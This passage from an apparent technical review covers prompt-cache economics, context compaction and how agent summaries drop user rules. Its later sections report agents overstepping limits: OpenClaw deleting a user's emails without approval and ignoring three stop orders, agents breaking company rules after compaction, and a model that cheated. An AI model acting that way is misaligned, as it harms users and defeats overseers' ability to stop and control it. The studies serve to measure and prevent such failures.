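| Break-even masking | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
| Summaries | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
| Reflection | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

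For the first two models, rolling masking saved 19–25% without a cache discount, but on the same runs it cost 87–116% more with cached input at a tenth of the price. For both models, rolling masking broke even near c = 0.5, far above current prices. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking halved the cost in most of their setups, but a team that pays a tenth of the price for cached input shouldn't count on that saving. Summaries saved money with Qwen3.8-27B at both prices, but the model's bug-fix rate was 7.8 points lower.

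Agents also behave differently when they can't see old results. To separate this effect from the cost of breaking the cache, Yang and colleagues replayed the unmasked runs with the masking rule applied but every action unchanged. The broken cache alone accounted for 90 of the 116 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 86 of the 87 for Qwen3-Coder. Most of the remainder came from agents rereading hidden text.

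The agent's behaviour mattered more in SWE-agent. Rolling masking cost 101% more there, and the broken cache explained only about half of the increase. With the agent's actions held fixed, batched and break-even masking would have saved 14–22%. In real runs, break-even masking cost 9.6% more than no masking because the runs grew from 92 to 116 steps. The inequality counts the tokens the harness removes but not any extra steps the agent then takes.

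Very long runs are the exception. GLM-4.7-Flash took 171 steps on average, so each removal had many later calls over which to recover its cost. Break-even masking made its runs 12.7% cheaper, and the model fixed more bugs because fewer runs hit the context limit. But none of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness stayed cheaper than leaving the history alone across the whole range of current prices.

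The costs are calculated from token counts and leave out any fee for writing to the cache. Including that fee would make frequent edits look more expensive. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. When Yang and colleagues ran different versions of an experiment side by side on one server, runs reused text that other runs had cached, which made a 36% increase in cost look like 8%.

### Stable text first and edits in batches

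Three remedies follow from the inequality. A harness can keep S small by putting changeable text near the end, shorten text before it enters the cache, or make several edits at once so that the cache breaks only once. *TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines all three.

One system replaces details that vary between tasks, such as directory paths and timestamps, with fixed placeholders, and moves tool definitions further back. On PinchBench, a set of everyday agent tasks, this raised the share of input read from the cache from 38.7% to 79.2%. The cost of running the benchmark with GPT-5.4-mini fell from $8.31 to $4.35, and the score stayed at about 81%.

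Trimming long tool results on arrival reduced the cost further, to $2.87. This doesn't invalidate the cache, because the provider has not cached the text yet. But the agent has to be able to fetch the full version. Without this, the score fell from 80.9% to 77.1% and the cost rose to $4.03, because the agent kept retrying. Yang and colleagues also found that truncating long outputs on arrival lengthened runs, from 52 to 60 commands, and raised their cost by 4%.

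When a history continues from one task to the next, a small second model checks which finished pieces of work are still useful every three turns, and the harness removes the rest in one batch. Checking at every turn broke the cache too often, and never removing anything cost the most. With all these measures, a series of PinchBench tasks cost $2.79 instead of $7.24. On another benchmark, Claw-Eval, the cost fell from $81.52 to $10.58, but the score fell from 63.4% to 60.8%.

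A fixed interval of three turns won't suit every agent, and break-even masking needs a guess at how many calls remain. Yao, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *CADOC*, avoid both. Their harness keeps recent steps in full and marks older files, logs and other tool results as pending. Eventually it replaces each with a short card that the agent can use to retrieve the original. Before each call, the harness works out three quantities:

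- G is the number of tokens that replacing all the pending items would save.
- W is the cost so far of having waited. It grows by cG with every call that still carries the pending items.
- H is the number of cached tokens after the newest pending item, which the provider would have to process again whenever the replacement happens.

It replaces everything pending as soon as

W + cG ≥ (1 − c)H.

Suppose H is 5,000, c is 0.1 and each call adds 1,000 removable tokens to the pending items. The right-hand side is 4,500. The left-hand side is 100 at the first call, 300 at the second and 600 at the third, and reaches 4,500 at the ninth, so the harness replaces nine items at once. When the steps are equal and arrive steadily, the rule gives the cheapest batch size. Shops face the same trade-off when ordering stock, since small orders mean frequent delivery charges and large ones mean higher storage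 costs.

In one recorded history, replacing every item as soon as possible removed 56% of the input tokens but raised the input cost by 3.7%. Yao and colleagues then tested their rule on series of tasks in which the history carried over from one task to the next.

| Benchmark | Solved with the full history | Solved with cards | Reduction in input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38 of 89 | 36 of 89 | 47% |
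| LongMemEval-V2 | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 42% |
| SWE-bench | 31 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 34% |

The inequality can explain much of the apparent conflict between these savings and the results of Yang and colleagues. Each run in their experiments was a single task. When a series of tasks shares one history, R is far larger, and much of the old text belongs to finished tasks. An agent that works for days in one session therefore has much more to gain from removing text than one that starts a new session for every bug.

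### Mistakes that disable the cache

Even with a sensible policy, a harness can get little from the cache because of a programming mistake. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 such mistakes that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents.

| Mistake | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harness turns caching on only for certain model names | 37 | Cline stopped caching for a Gemini model after a change of name |
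| It miscounts cached tokens | 23 | Cline always reported that it had written none to the cache |
| It rebuilds the start of the prompt differently each time | 15 | Hermes did this with its system prompt, which raised costs by about 75% |
| It puts a changing value in the cached text | 13 | Goose had a clock in its system prompt |
| It sends a cache marker that the provider doesn't accept | 10 | Nanobot sent Anthropic's marker to GPT and Gemini models |
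| It writes the same content differently each time | 10 | Hermes gave tool calls random identifiers |
| It changes earlier text between turns | 9 | OpenClaw deleted old images after three turns |

In the other three cases, the harness attached the cache marker to a message that kept changing. Only 12 of the 120 mistakes caused a crash. The other 108 produced no error, because an agent gives the same answers with or without a cache. Most made the agent slower and more expensive, and 22 of them distorted the usage figures a developer would check. The collection includes only mistakes that someone noticed, so silent ones are probably an even larger share of all mistakes.

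Most of the fixes were small, such as sorting a list before sending it or asking whether a provider supports caching instead of checking the model's name. The researchers also wrote a program to look for these patterns, and it found 32 more mistakes in 571 other projects, including one in an official Anthropic software library.

### When meaning and the cache conflict

Some text belongs near the front of the context because everything else depends on it, but it changes so often that keeping it there prevents later calls from reusing what follows. The current time is the simplest example. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about one's own documents, began its system prompt with the time to a fraction of a second, so no call could reuse the instructions after it. The developers shortened the time to the date, which keeps the prompt stable for a day but omits the hour. A program that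 needs the exact time could put it at the end of the context.

The same choice arises when a user changes a project rule halfway through a session. The new rule belongs with the other instructions, in place of the old one, but editing a line near the front of a 100,000-token context at c = 0.1 adds the equivalent of about 90,000 uncached tokens to the next call. Appending a 50-token correction adds only 50. Appending is usually better for a large model that loses at most two or three points from a bad position. The risk is that it leaves the old rule in the context, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) finds that models rely too heavily on the first of several conflicting pieces of evidence.

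Repeating a plan at the end of the context conflicts with caching less than it seems to. The harness can delete the previous copy at each call, since only new text comes after it. A 300-token plan therefore adds 300 uncached tokens per call, or 30,000 over 100 calls. This costs about nine times as much as leaving one copy at the front, but it is little compared with the rest of a long run. The harness has to put any cache marker before the plan, or it will mark a message that keeps changing.

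After compaction, or after a pause long enough for the cache to expire, the provider has to process most of the prompt again anyway. The harness can then move corrected rules to the front, delete the old versions and update the working directory with almost no extra processing.

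## Letting the model decide when to shorten its context

The break-even rule and the compaction limits in Claude Code and Codex are based on token counts, regardless of whether the agent has just finished a subtask or is halfway through one. The model can judge that better than the harness, so several recent systems let it decide when to compact. Some give the model only tools and instructions, and others train it. A few of the strongest current models save a lot of money with instructions alone, while smaller ones have mostly needed regular prompting or training.

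### What a threshold can get wrong

A high threshold for shortening the context leaves dead ends and old pages in it for many steps, while a low one can trigger shortening in the middle of a subtask and remove a result the agent was about to use. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a search agent that had to verify four facts to reach the answer "Medusa mushroom". Summaries at fixed intervals erased facts it had already verified, and it guessed "Morel mushroom".

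In one test of a fixed schedule, Qwen3-4B worked on olympiad mathematics problems and summarised its reasoning 12 times, at regular intervals. Its answer changed from wrong to right after a summary 1,486 times, and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping every summary when the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No agent could follow that rule in practice, because it requires the answer key. The 11.5-point gain also overstates what better timing could achieve, because protecting every right answer would raise the score even if timing didn't matter.

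A threshold does guarantee that the context never overflows, and systems that let the model decide often keep one as a fallback.

### Two tools and a paragraph of guidance

Busch and colleagues gave their seven models two tools for managing context. With compact_context, the model writes a summary and marks where the recent text to keep begins. The harness archives everything between the system prompt and that point, and replaces it with the summary and an index of the archived tool results so that the model can recall them. With curate_context, the model replaces individual tool results with one-line notes.

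The system prompt includes instructions to compact the context after finishing a substantial piece of work, clean up smaller clutter along the way, and preserve facts and standing instructions from the user. It also includes a warning that every rewrite breaks the prompt cache. After 25 batches of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, the harness adds a one-line hint that a review is due. The model can ignore this hint.

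The sessions imitated a user who brings one task after another to the same chat. Three mixed sessions of 101–115 turns combined short programming exercises with SciCode problems, which are scientific programs whose later steps call functions from earlier ones. Three hard sessions of 35–36 turns combined more SciCode problems with tasks from SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. One session of 212 turns produced about 1.5 million tokens of history. The researchers planted facts and standing instructions (such as ending every reply with a certain code) among the tasks. They also planted values from files and then deleted the files, so that only the conversation contained those values.

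These are the results for the mixed sessions. The two middle columns count tool calls over all three.

| Model | Compactions | Curations | SciCode steps passed of 80, with tools / without | Cost per session, with tools / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 77 / 80 | $4.80 / $8.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 17 | 71 / 72 | $5.03 / $7.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 10 | 71 / 76 | $31.61 / $60.39 |
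| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 46 | 70 / 69 | $19.46 / $19.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 65 / 73 | $4.50 / $5.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 50 / 49 | $2.71 / $2.72 |
| Muse Wonder | 0 | 38 | 53 / 56 | $17.16 / $14.35 |

Opus, Sol and Astra compacted regularly, mostly at 50,000–80,000 tokens. Fable relied on many small cuts. Haiku and Muse Wonder never compacted in these sessions (Haiku did once in the hard sessions), and their curations broke the cache without shortening the context much. Sonnet lost the most steps but compacted in only one of its three sessions, so some of that loss may be chance.

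Astra's saving was much larger than Fable's mainly because their cached tokens are priced differently. A cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price with Astra and a fortieth with Fable, so a long cached history is much cheaper to keep with Fable. If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the input price with both, Astra would have saved 26% and Fable 17%.

On the hard sessions, the tools cut costs by 16% for Opus and 58% for Sol. Both models also scored higher with the tools: of 51 steps and tasks, Opus completed 39, up from 35, and Sol completed 37, up from 34. Fable scored lower, mostly because it solved three Terminal-Bench tasks instead of six.

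With the tools, every model recalled every planted fact. In the mixed sessions, Opus passed 507 memory checks in which a compaction came between the fact and the question. But the other harnesses also scored at or near 100%, so the test was too easy to show which compaction method preserves more.

### The comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Busch and colleagues also ran the mixed sessions through Claude Code with the same Opus model. At its default setting, Claude Code never compacted, its context reached 277,000 tokens, and a session cost $9.35 on average. With an explicit window of 200,000 tokens, it compacted once per session, at about 168,000 tokens, and cost $7.31. CTXAgent cost $4.80 per session, 34% less than the 200,000-token setting and 49% less than the default. Success rates did not differ significantly.

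Not all of this saving came from letting the model decide. In a separate set of short chats, neither harness compacted with Opus, but CTXAgent still cost 21% less. Claude Code's context in those chats peaked about 13,000–15,000 tokens higher, probably because it starts with longer instructions and tool definitions. The study also didn't test Claude Code with a threshold near 70,000 tokens, where Opus usually chose to compact, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing a good moment and how much from compacting earlier.

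With Sol, however, CTXAgent cost 16% more than Codex at a 200,000-token window on the mixed sessions. On the 212-turn session, CTXAgent cost $26.29 and Codex cost $12.14. Sol compacted about eight times per mixed session and wrote long summaries. In the longest session, it produced five times as many output tokens as it did in Codex. A team that lets the model decide when to compact should check the model's output tokens as well as the size of its context.

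### Models that have to be asked

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested smaller or older open-weight models, which used a compaction tool badly on their own. Their system, SelfCompact, therefore makes the model consider the question at regular intervals:

1. After a set number of tokens or tool calls, the harness appends a rubric, a short list of conditions for and against compacting.
2. The model checks the conditions and quotes evidence from its own history. A finished subtask favours compaction, while being stuck or in the middle of a derivation counts against it.
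3. If the model answers "compress", it writes a summary, and the harness keeps only the summary and the original task.
4. If it answers "continue", the harness removes the rubric and the answer, and the run goes on as before.

The harness appends the rubric at the end, so the model can reuse the cached history and the question adds little computation. Across three search benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6% without compaction, 41.5% with a compaction threshold at 30% of the window, and 46.4% with SelfCompact. With the tool but no rubric, it scored 41.0%, no better than with the threshold. Two larger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, also scored 4 to 5 points higher with SelfCompact than with the threshold.

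SelfCompact cost about half as much as running without compaction. In the paper's search experiments, two of the three models cost at least a third more per question with SelfCompact than with fixed-interval summaries. Those results don't support the paper's claim that SelfCompact is much cheaper than such summaries.

Li, Zhang and colleagues suggested that frontier models might manage without the rubric, which was largely true of Opus 5.5 and Sol but not of Haiku. The two designs are also more alike than they look, since the paragraph in CTXAgent gives much the same advice as the rubric. The main difference is that SelfCompact requires the model to answer each time, whereas a model in CTXAgent can ignore the advice and the hints.

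*Context Language Models* (2026) gives the model more freedom. The harness copies the live context into a file, which the model edits with ordinary shell commands. Each edit changes what the model sees next, and if the model makes no edits, the context grows as usual. According to Busch and colleagues, without extra training, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better this way than with SelfCompact or Codex-style summaries. A 9-billion-parameter model had only limited success.

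A model that can rewrite its whole context can also delete the user's instructions. *Editing as Language* (2026) restricts which blocks of context the model can change. Each block has a short address, the model outputs edits to particular addresses along with its next action, and the harness checks whether those edits are allowed. The model needs training to do this because ordinary records of agents at work contain no such edits.

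Even a strong model may not use the tools it has for shortening its context. GPT-5.5 almost never used them in one harness and never used them in another. Its successors Sol and Astra compacted readily in a third harness, CTXAgent, but the prompts and tasks were different too, so the change of model may not fully explain the result.

### Training examples of when to compact

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks, then makes what it did in the successful attempts more likely. It can't reinforce good compaction if the model never compacts well. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B, which answered questions about whole novels by searching them, with at most 20,000 tokens in context. The model could write notes at any time. When the context filled during training, the harness discarded everything except the task and the notes.

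When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the model practically stopped compacting within 20 training steps and reached 57.5% accuracy. When trained only on about 6,000 example runs, it compacted often but scored 42.4%. Training on the examples first and then with reinforcement learning produced a score of 66.3%. MEMENTO's final version also retried low-confidence answers, which raised the score to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, a much larger model, scored 74.3% with the entire book in its context, but cost more than 26 times as much as that final version.

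The examples came from GLM-5.3, which answered questions in the same harness and afterwards inserted notes into the runs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, corrected the agent while it was still working:

1. Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on programming tasks and proposed each action. It rarely compacted by itself, even with rules for doing so in its prompt.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, judged whether this was a good point to compact, whether the summary was accurate and complete, and whether the next actions followed from it.
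3. If something was wrong, the judge wrote a correction, and the harness carried out the corrected version.
4. The agent continued from there, so the rest of the run showed what happens after a good decision.

They collected 1,052 runs this way, more than half of which taught the agent how to write the summary. Training on these runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 30.4% to 32.2%. A comparable method that inserts compaction calls into finished runs reached 31.0%, so correcting the agent as it worked gave at most a small advantage.

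A model also has to learn when not to shorten its context. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task with and without context tools. A larger model, given the correct answer, reviewed the attempts. In runs without the tools, it added a compaction where the agent was repeating itself or had gathered enough to summarise. In runs with the tools, it replaced premature compactions with another search or a final answer. The smaller model then resumed from the corrected step and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

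### Which summary deserves the credit

After these examples, AutoCompact and MEMENTO continue with reinforcement learning, in which the main reward comes at the end of the task. Such a reward says little about which summary helped. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives attempt i the value

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

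where the reward Rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt shares its value. If a successful run contained a poor summary that the agent recovered from by rereading files, training makes that summary more likely. An excellent summary in a run that failed for another reason becomes less likely. These errors should average out over enough attempts, but long runs are expensive and may contain several summaries each.

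As the model learns to write different summaries, the contexts it acts in also change. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by calculating separate training signals for summaries and actions.

MEMENTO rewards the model for valid notes as well as for a correct answer. Notes are valid if the model writes at least one before each reset but fewer than five in total, does some work before each note, and doesn't repeat itself. These rules are easy to check, but they don't measure whether a note is useful.

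Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, keep a token threshold for when to compact and train only what the model writes and does. Actions and summaries share the final reward, and a second model, called the critic, estimates the chance of success at each token for comparison. Each compaction splits the run into segments. If training treats each segment separately, an early summary looks as though it came just before the outcome. The researchers therefore multiply the credit in each segment by

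(γλ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is slightly less than 1. If γλ were 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens followed, the credit would shrink to 37%. This accounts for the distance between a summary and the outcome, but it still doesn't show whether the summary contributed to it.

CompactionRL raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the researchers excluded summaries from the training signal, the scores were 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the gain on SWE-bench therefore came from practice at working from summaries, while nearly all the gain on Terminal-Bench depended on training the model to write them. The method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

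A more direct signal comes from asking whether a summary changes what the agent does next. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, define the distortion of a summary m as

D(m) = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) ).

Here h is the history before compaction, h̃ is the shortened version containing m, and s is everything since the compaction. π gives the model's probabilities for its next token, and the KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The sum covers every token the agent writes until the next compaction. Training rewards summaries with low distortion and pushes the actions after a compaction towards those the model would have taken with the full history. Min and colleagues used a similar distance to measure compaction, but RECAP uses its distance to train the model. In RECAP, a threshold also determines when compaction happens.

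With a 32,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored as follows.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Plus the reward for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Plus the correction of actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Plus both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Neither addition had much effect alone, and rewarding the summaries directly lowered one score. The BrowseComp-Plus differences are less certain because that test had only 150 questions and scores varied by several points between runs.

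RECAP's signal also assumes that the agent behaves best with its full history. If the history contains a false goal, such as the search for tea in the Pokémon run, a summary that corrects the goal has higher distortion than one that preserves it. The final reward can counteract this, but that reward has all the difficulties described above.

### How much of the gain comes from compaction

After reinforcement learning, AutoCompact's final version solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 9.2 percentage points more than the original model. It may have improved because it compacts its context well or simply because it programs better. To test this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran the trained model again but ignored its requests to compact, so it kept its full history.

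Compaction added 19.9 points with a budget of $0.10 per task, but only 1.9 points with $4.00. At the higher budget, most of the improvement came from other changes in the model's behavior. Even the 1.9 points may be slightly too high, because the model was trained to receive a summary when it requested one, and it didn't get one in the test without compaction. The study doesn't include a version trained by reinforcement learning without compaction, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required compaction at all.

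CompactionRL compares GLM-4.5-Air with and without compaction. The model scored 64.0% when trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, and 66.4% with compaction. The compacting version held only 80,000 tokens at a time, but it could use up to 320,000 over the whole run, twice as many as the other version.

Before any training, the tools raised Qwen3.5-9B's BrowseComp-Plus score from 57.0% to 63.5%. ACM's training then raised it to 72.7%, but some of that second gain probably came from better searching, because the larger model's guidance covered ordinary searches as well as compactions.

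### Delegating a subtask

An agent can keep the work of a subtask out of its main context instead of removing it later. The agent describes the subtask to a sub-agent, which works in a separate context and returns a short report. If the sub-agent reads 50,000 tokens of files and returns a 1,000-token report, the main context grows by only about 1,000 tokens, and its cache stays valid.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) trains a model to decide when to shorten its context. The model calls "branch" to begin a subtask and "return" to end it. The harness then removes the intermediate steps from the context and keeps the outcome. Training covers the main thread and all its branches together, and adds a reward for good branching to the one given at the end of the task. In *Context Language Models*, the model can start a sub-agent by creating another context file and stop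 it by deleting the file.

The best-known evidence for sub-agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead Claude Opus 4 agent sent questions to several Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from separating the contexts.

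Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against splitting a task among sub-agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Every action involves decisions that nobody writes down, and agents that can't see one another's work may decide differently. Yan's example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, another makes a bird that doesn't fit it, and the main agent has to combine the two. Giving both sub-agents the original request doesn't help, because it doesn't specify a style. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the steps in order with the full record and, for very long tasks, a model trained to compress that record.

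Anthropic agrees with part of this, noting that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that sub-agents are poorly suited to work with many dependencies. Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, replied to both companies in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) that reading is easier to divide than writing. Pieces of code written separately have to work together, while reports on different web pages don't. This suggests letting sub-agents search and report while one agent makes all the edits.

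Context-Folding avoids part of Yan's problem because a branch continues from the main thread's history and can see the decisions made there. The main thread still loses any decision that the branch made but didn't report. If a branch chooses a date format while fixing one file, the main agent may choose a different format in the next file.

Hand-offs between sessions have the same weakness, even though only one agent works at a time. The new session starts with a clean context, which contains the user's earlier instructions only if the old session included them in the hand-off. The coding agent Amp has replaced compaction with a briefing that the model writes for a new session, and Cline, another coding agent, lets the model propose a new task with a summary carried over. Busch and colleagues note that neither product's makers measured the drawbacks or benefits.

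## How instructions are lost in summaries

A user's instructions can also disappear within a single session, when the harness compacts the history. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted emails after losing an instruction this way. According to the posts that Willison reproduced, Yue had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. Screenshots show it continuing after three orders to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

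Yue's explanation is that the compaction lost the original instruction. That is plausible, but it rests on Yue's account alone, and Yue had doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes a later reply in which Yue says she had tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand but may have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop.

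### Why a summary drops rules

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, point out that removing a standing instruction leaves the task's main goal intact. An agent can therefore keep sorting an inbox after losing the instruction to wait for approval. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suspect that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, which may leave out rules it needs only to continue correctly. *Context Compaction Theory* notes that the summariser has to finish before the next request arrives, so it can't know whether an old rule is about to matter.

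The wording of the compaction prompt only partly explains why summaries lose instructions. Anthropic's default prompt asks for the current state, next steps and lessons learned, and doesn't mention rules. But OpenClaw's prompt, called Pi, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, so Yue's agent probably lost the instruction even though the prompt asked for constraints.

Summaries are more likely to lose older rules. When Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b summarise 100,000-token agent histories with the Pi prompt, the summaries kept a rule 36% of the time if it was in the user's first message, 57% if it was in the middle and 80% if it was in the last message. Halving the length of the history raised the rate for rules in the first message to 59% and barely changed the rate for those in the last. The researchers think summaries keep rules more often when the rules are close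 to the request for a summary. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, and so did repeating it, though more than about 30 repetitions added nothing. Hostile text that the agent has read can also influence what a summary keeps.

### How often rules disappear

To test Yue's explanation, Wang and colleagues gave a gpt-oss-120b agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "keep going". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30.

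The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that continued from a summary without the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) that continued from a summary with it. These rates are less certain than the number of sessions suggests, because the 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times. When the rule was restated in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of them, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The delete tool had no approval check of its own. A check in the harness would have stopped all of these deletions, whatever the summary contained.

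The main experiment inserted 15 different rules into long histories and checked whether each rule was still in the compacted version. The table gives the share of rules kept when they appeared in the first message. The histories were 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and 100,000 for the other methods.

| Method | Agent sessions with tools | Research runs | Long chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
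| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate list of rules | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

The paper's headline average of 17% covers every method except the separate list. It includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without those two, the average is about 23%, and the range is so wide that neither average is a good guide to a particular system. The chats were an extreme case because each one joined about 128 separate conversations.

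The researchers also let the agent act freely on six of the rules. It complied 73% of the time with the full history, 32% after compaction, and 28% when nobody had given it the rule. With the rule directly after the summary, it complied almost every time, so a short context that contains the rule worked better than the full history.

### Finding the cause

An agent might break a rule after compaction because the summary omitted the rule or because the summary confused the agent. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tried to distinguish these causes. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and handled some ordinary requests. Then it received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the resulting tool call for the forbidden action.

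Seven models went through 1,323 episodes, 189 under each of seven conditions. No model broke a rule while it could see the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they were given no rule, they took the action the rule would have forbidden in 47% of episodes.

For 81 of the compaction episodes, three other models judged whether the summary still contained the rule. A majority found the rule in 18 summaries, and the agent broke it in none of those episodes. In the other 63, the agent broke the rule 40% of the time. Chen ran a stronger test by editing the summary directly. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the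 same summary. Nothing else in the summary had changed, so the missing rule must have caused the violations.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the violation rates, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

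GLM's good record came from its own summaries, since it broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. That slightly overstates the result, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was the agent. But testing the agent alone isn't enough to judge how safe it will be after compaction, especially if a cheaper model writes the summaries.

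### Which rules are most at risk

Five of the nine tasks involved company rules that no model could have guessed, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in languages other than English. The other four involved safety norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the safety norms. The summaries may well have dropped both kinds, but a model can still follow a norm it learned in training when the norm is missing from its context. A safety test that covers only well-known dangers could therefore miss most of the problem.

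Where the harness keeps the rule also matters. In a test with three models and the five company rules, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in the system message, because the harness did not compact that message. Putting rules there is the simplest protection, but it works only for rules that the operator knows before the session starts, and Yue's instruction came in the middle of a conversation.

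### Tight summaries and ordinary ones

Both studies compressed the history heavily. The summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiment were on average about 182 times shorter than the history, so 100,000 tokens shrank to roughly 550. By contrast, the median compaction in GitHub Copilot removes about 73% of the prompt. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit, and found that loosening it from 15 to 300 words raised the survival rate of rules from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%. But violations rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction, and long sessions often have several rounds.

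Salle and colleagues used larger models and an ordinary compaction prompt with an instruction to include constraints that should persist. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. Larger models writing longer summaries therefore also lose rules, though the number varies a great deal between models. In CTXAgent, where the model was prompted to preserve standing instructions, the newer Opus 5.5 recalled everything the researchers tested.

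Summaries did better in 44 real users' coding sessions with Claude Code, where the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated. Summaries lost only 6% of the constraints describing a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't record an instruction to leave a folder alone.

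How much harm this does is less clear. In the program-building runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after a summary dropped it and 0.3% after a summary kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real sessions, the agent violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of 137 preserved ones, which could also be chance. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Compaction also didn't cause every violation, since Opus 4.6 usually cheated before its first compaction.

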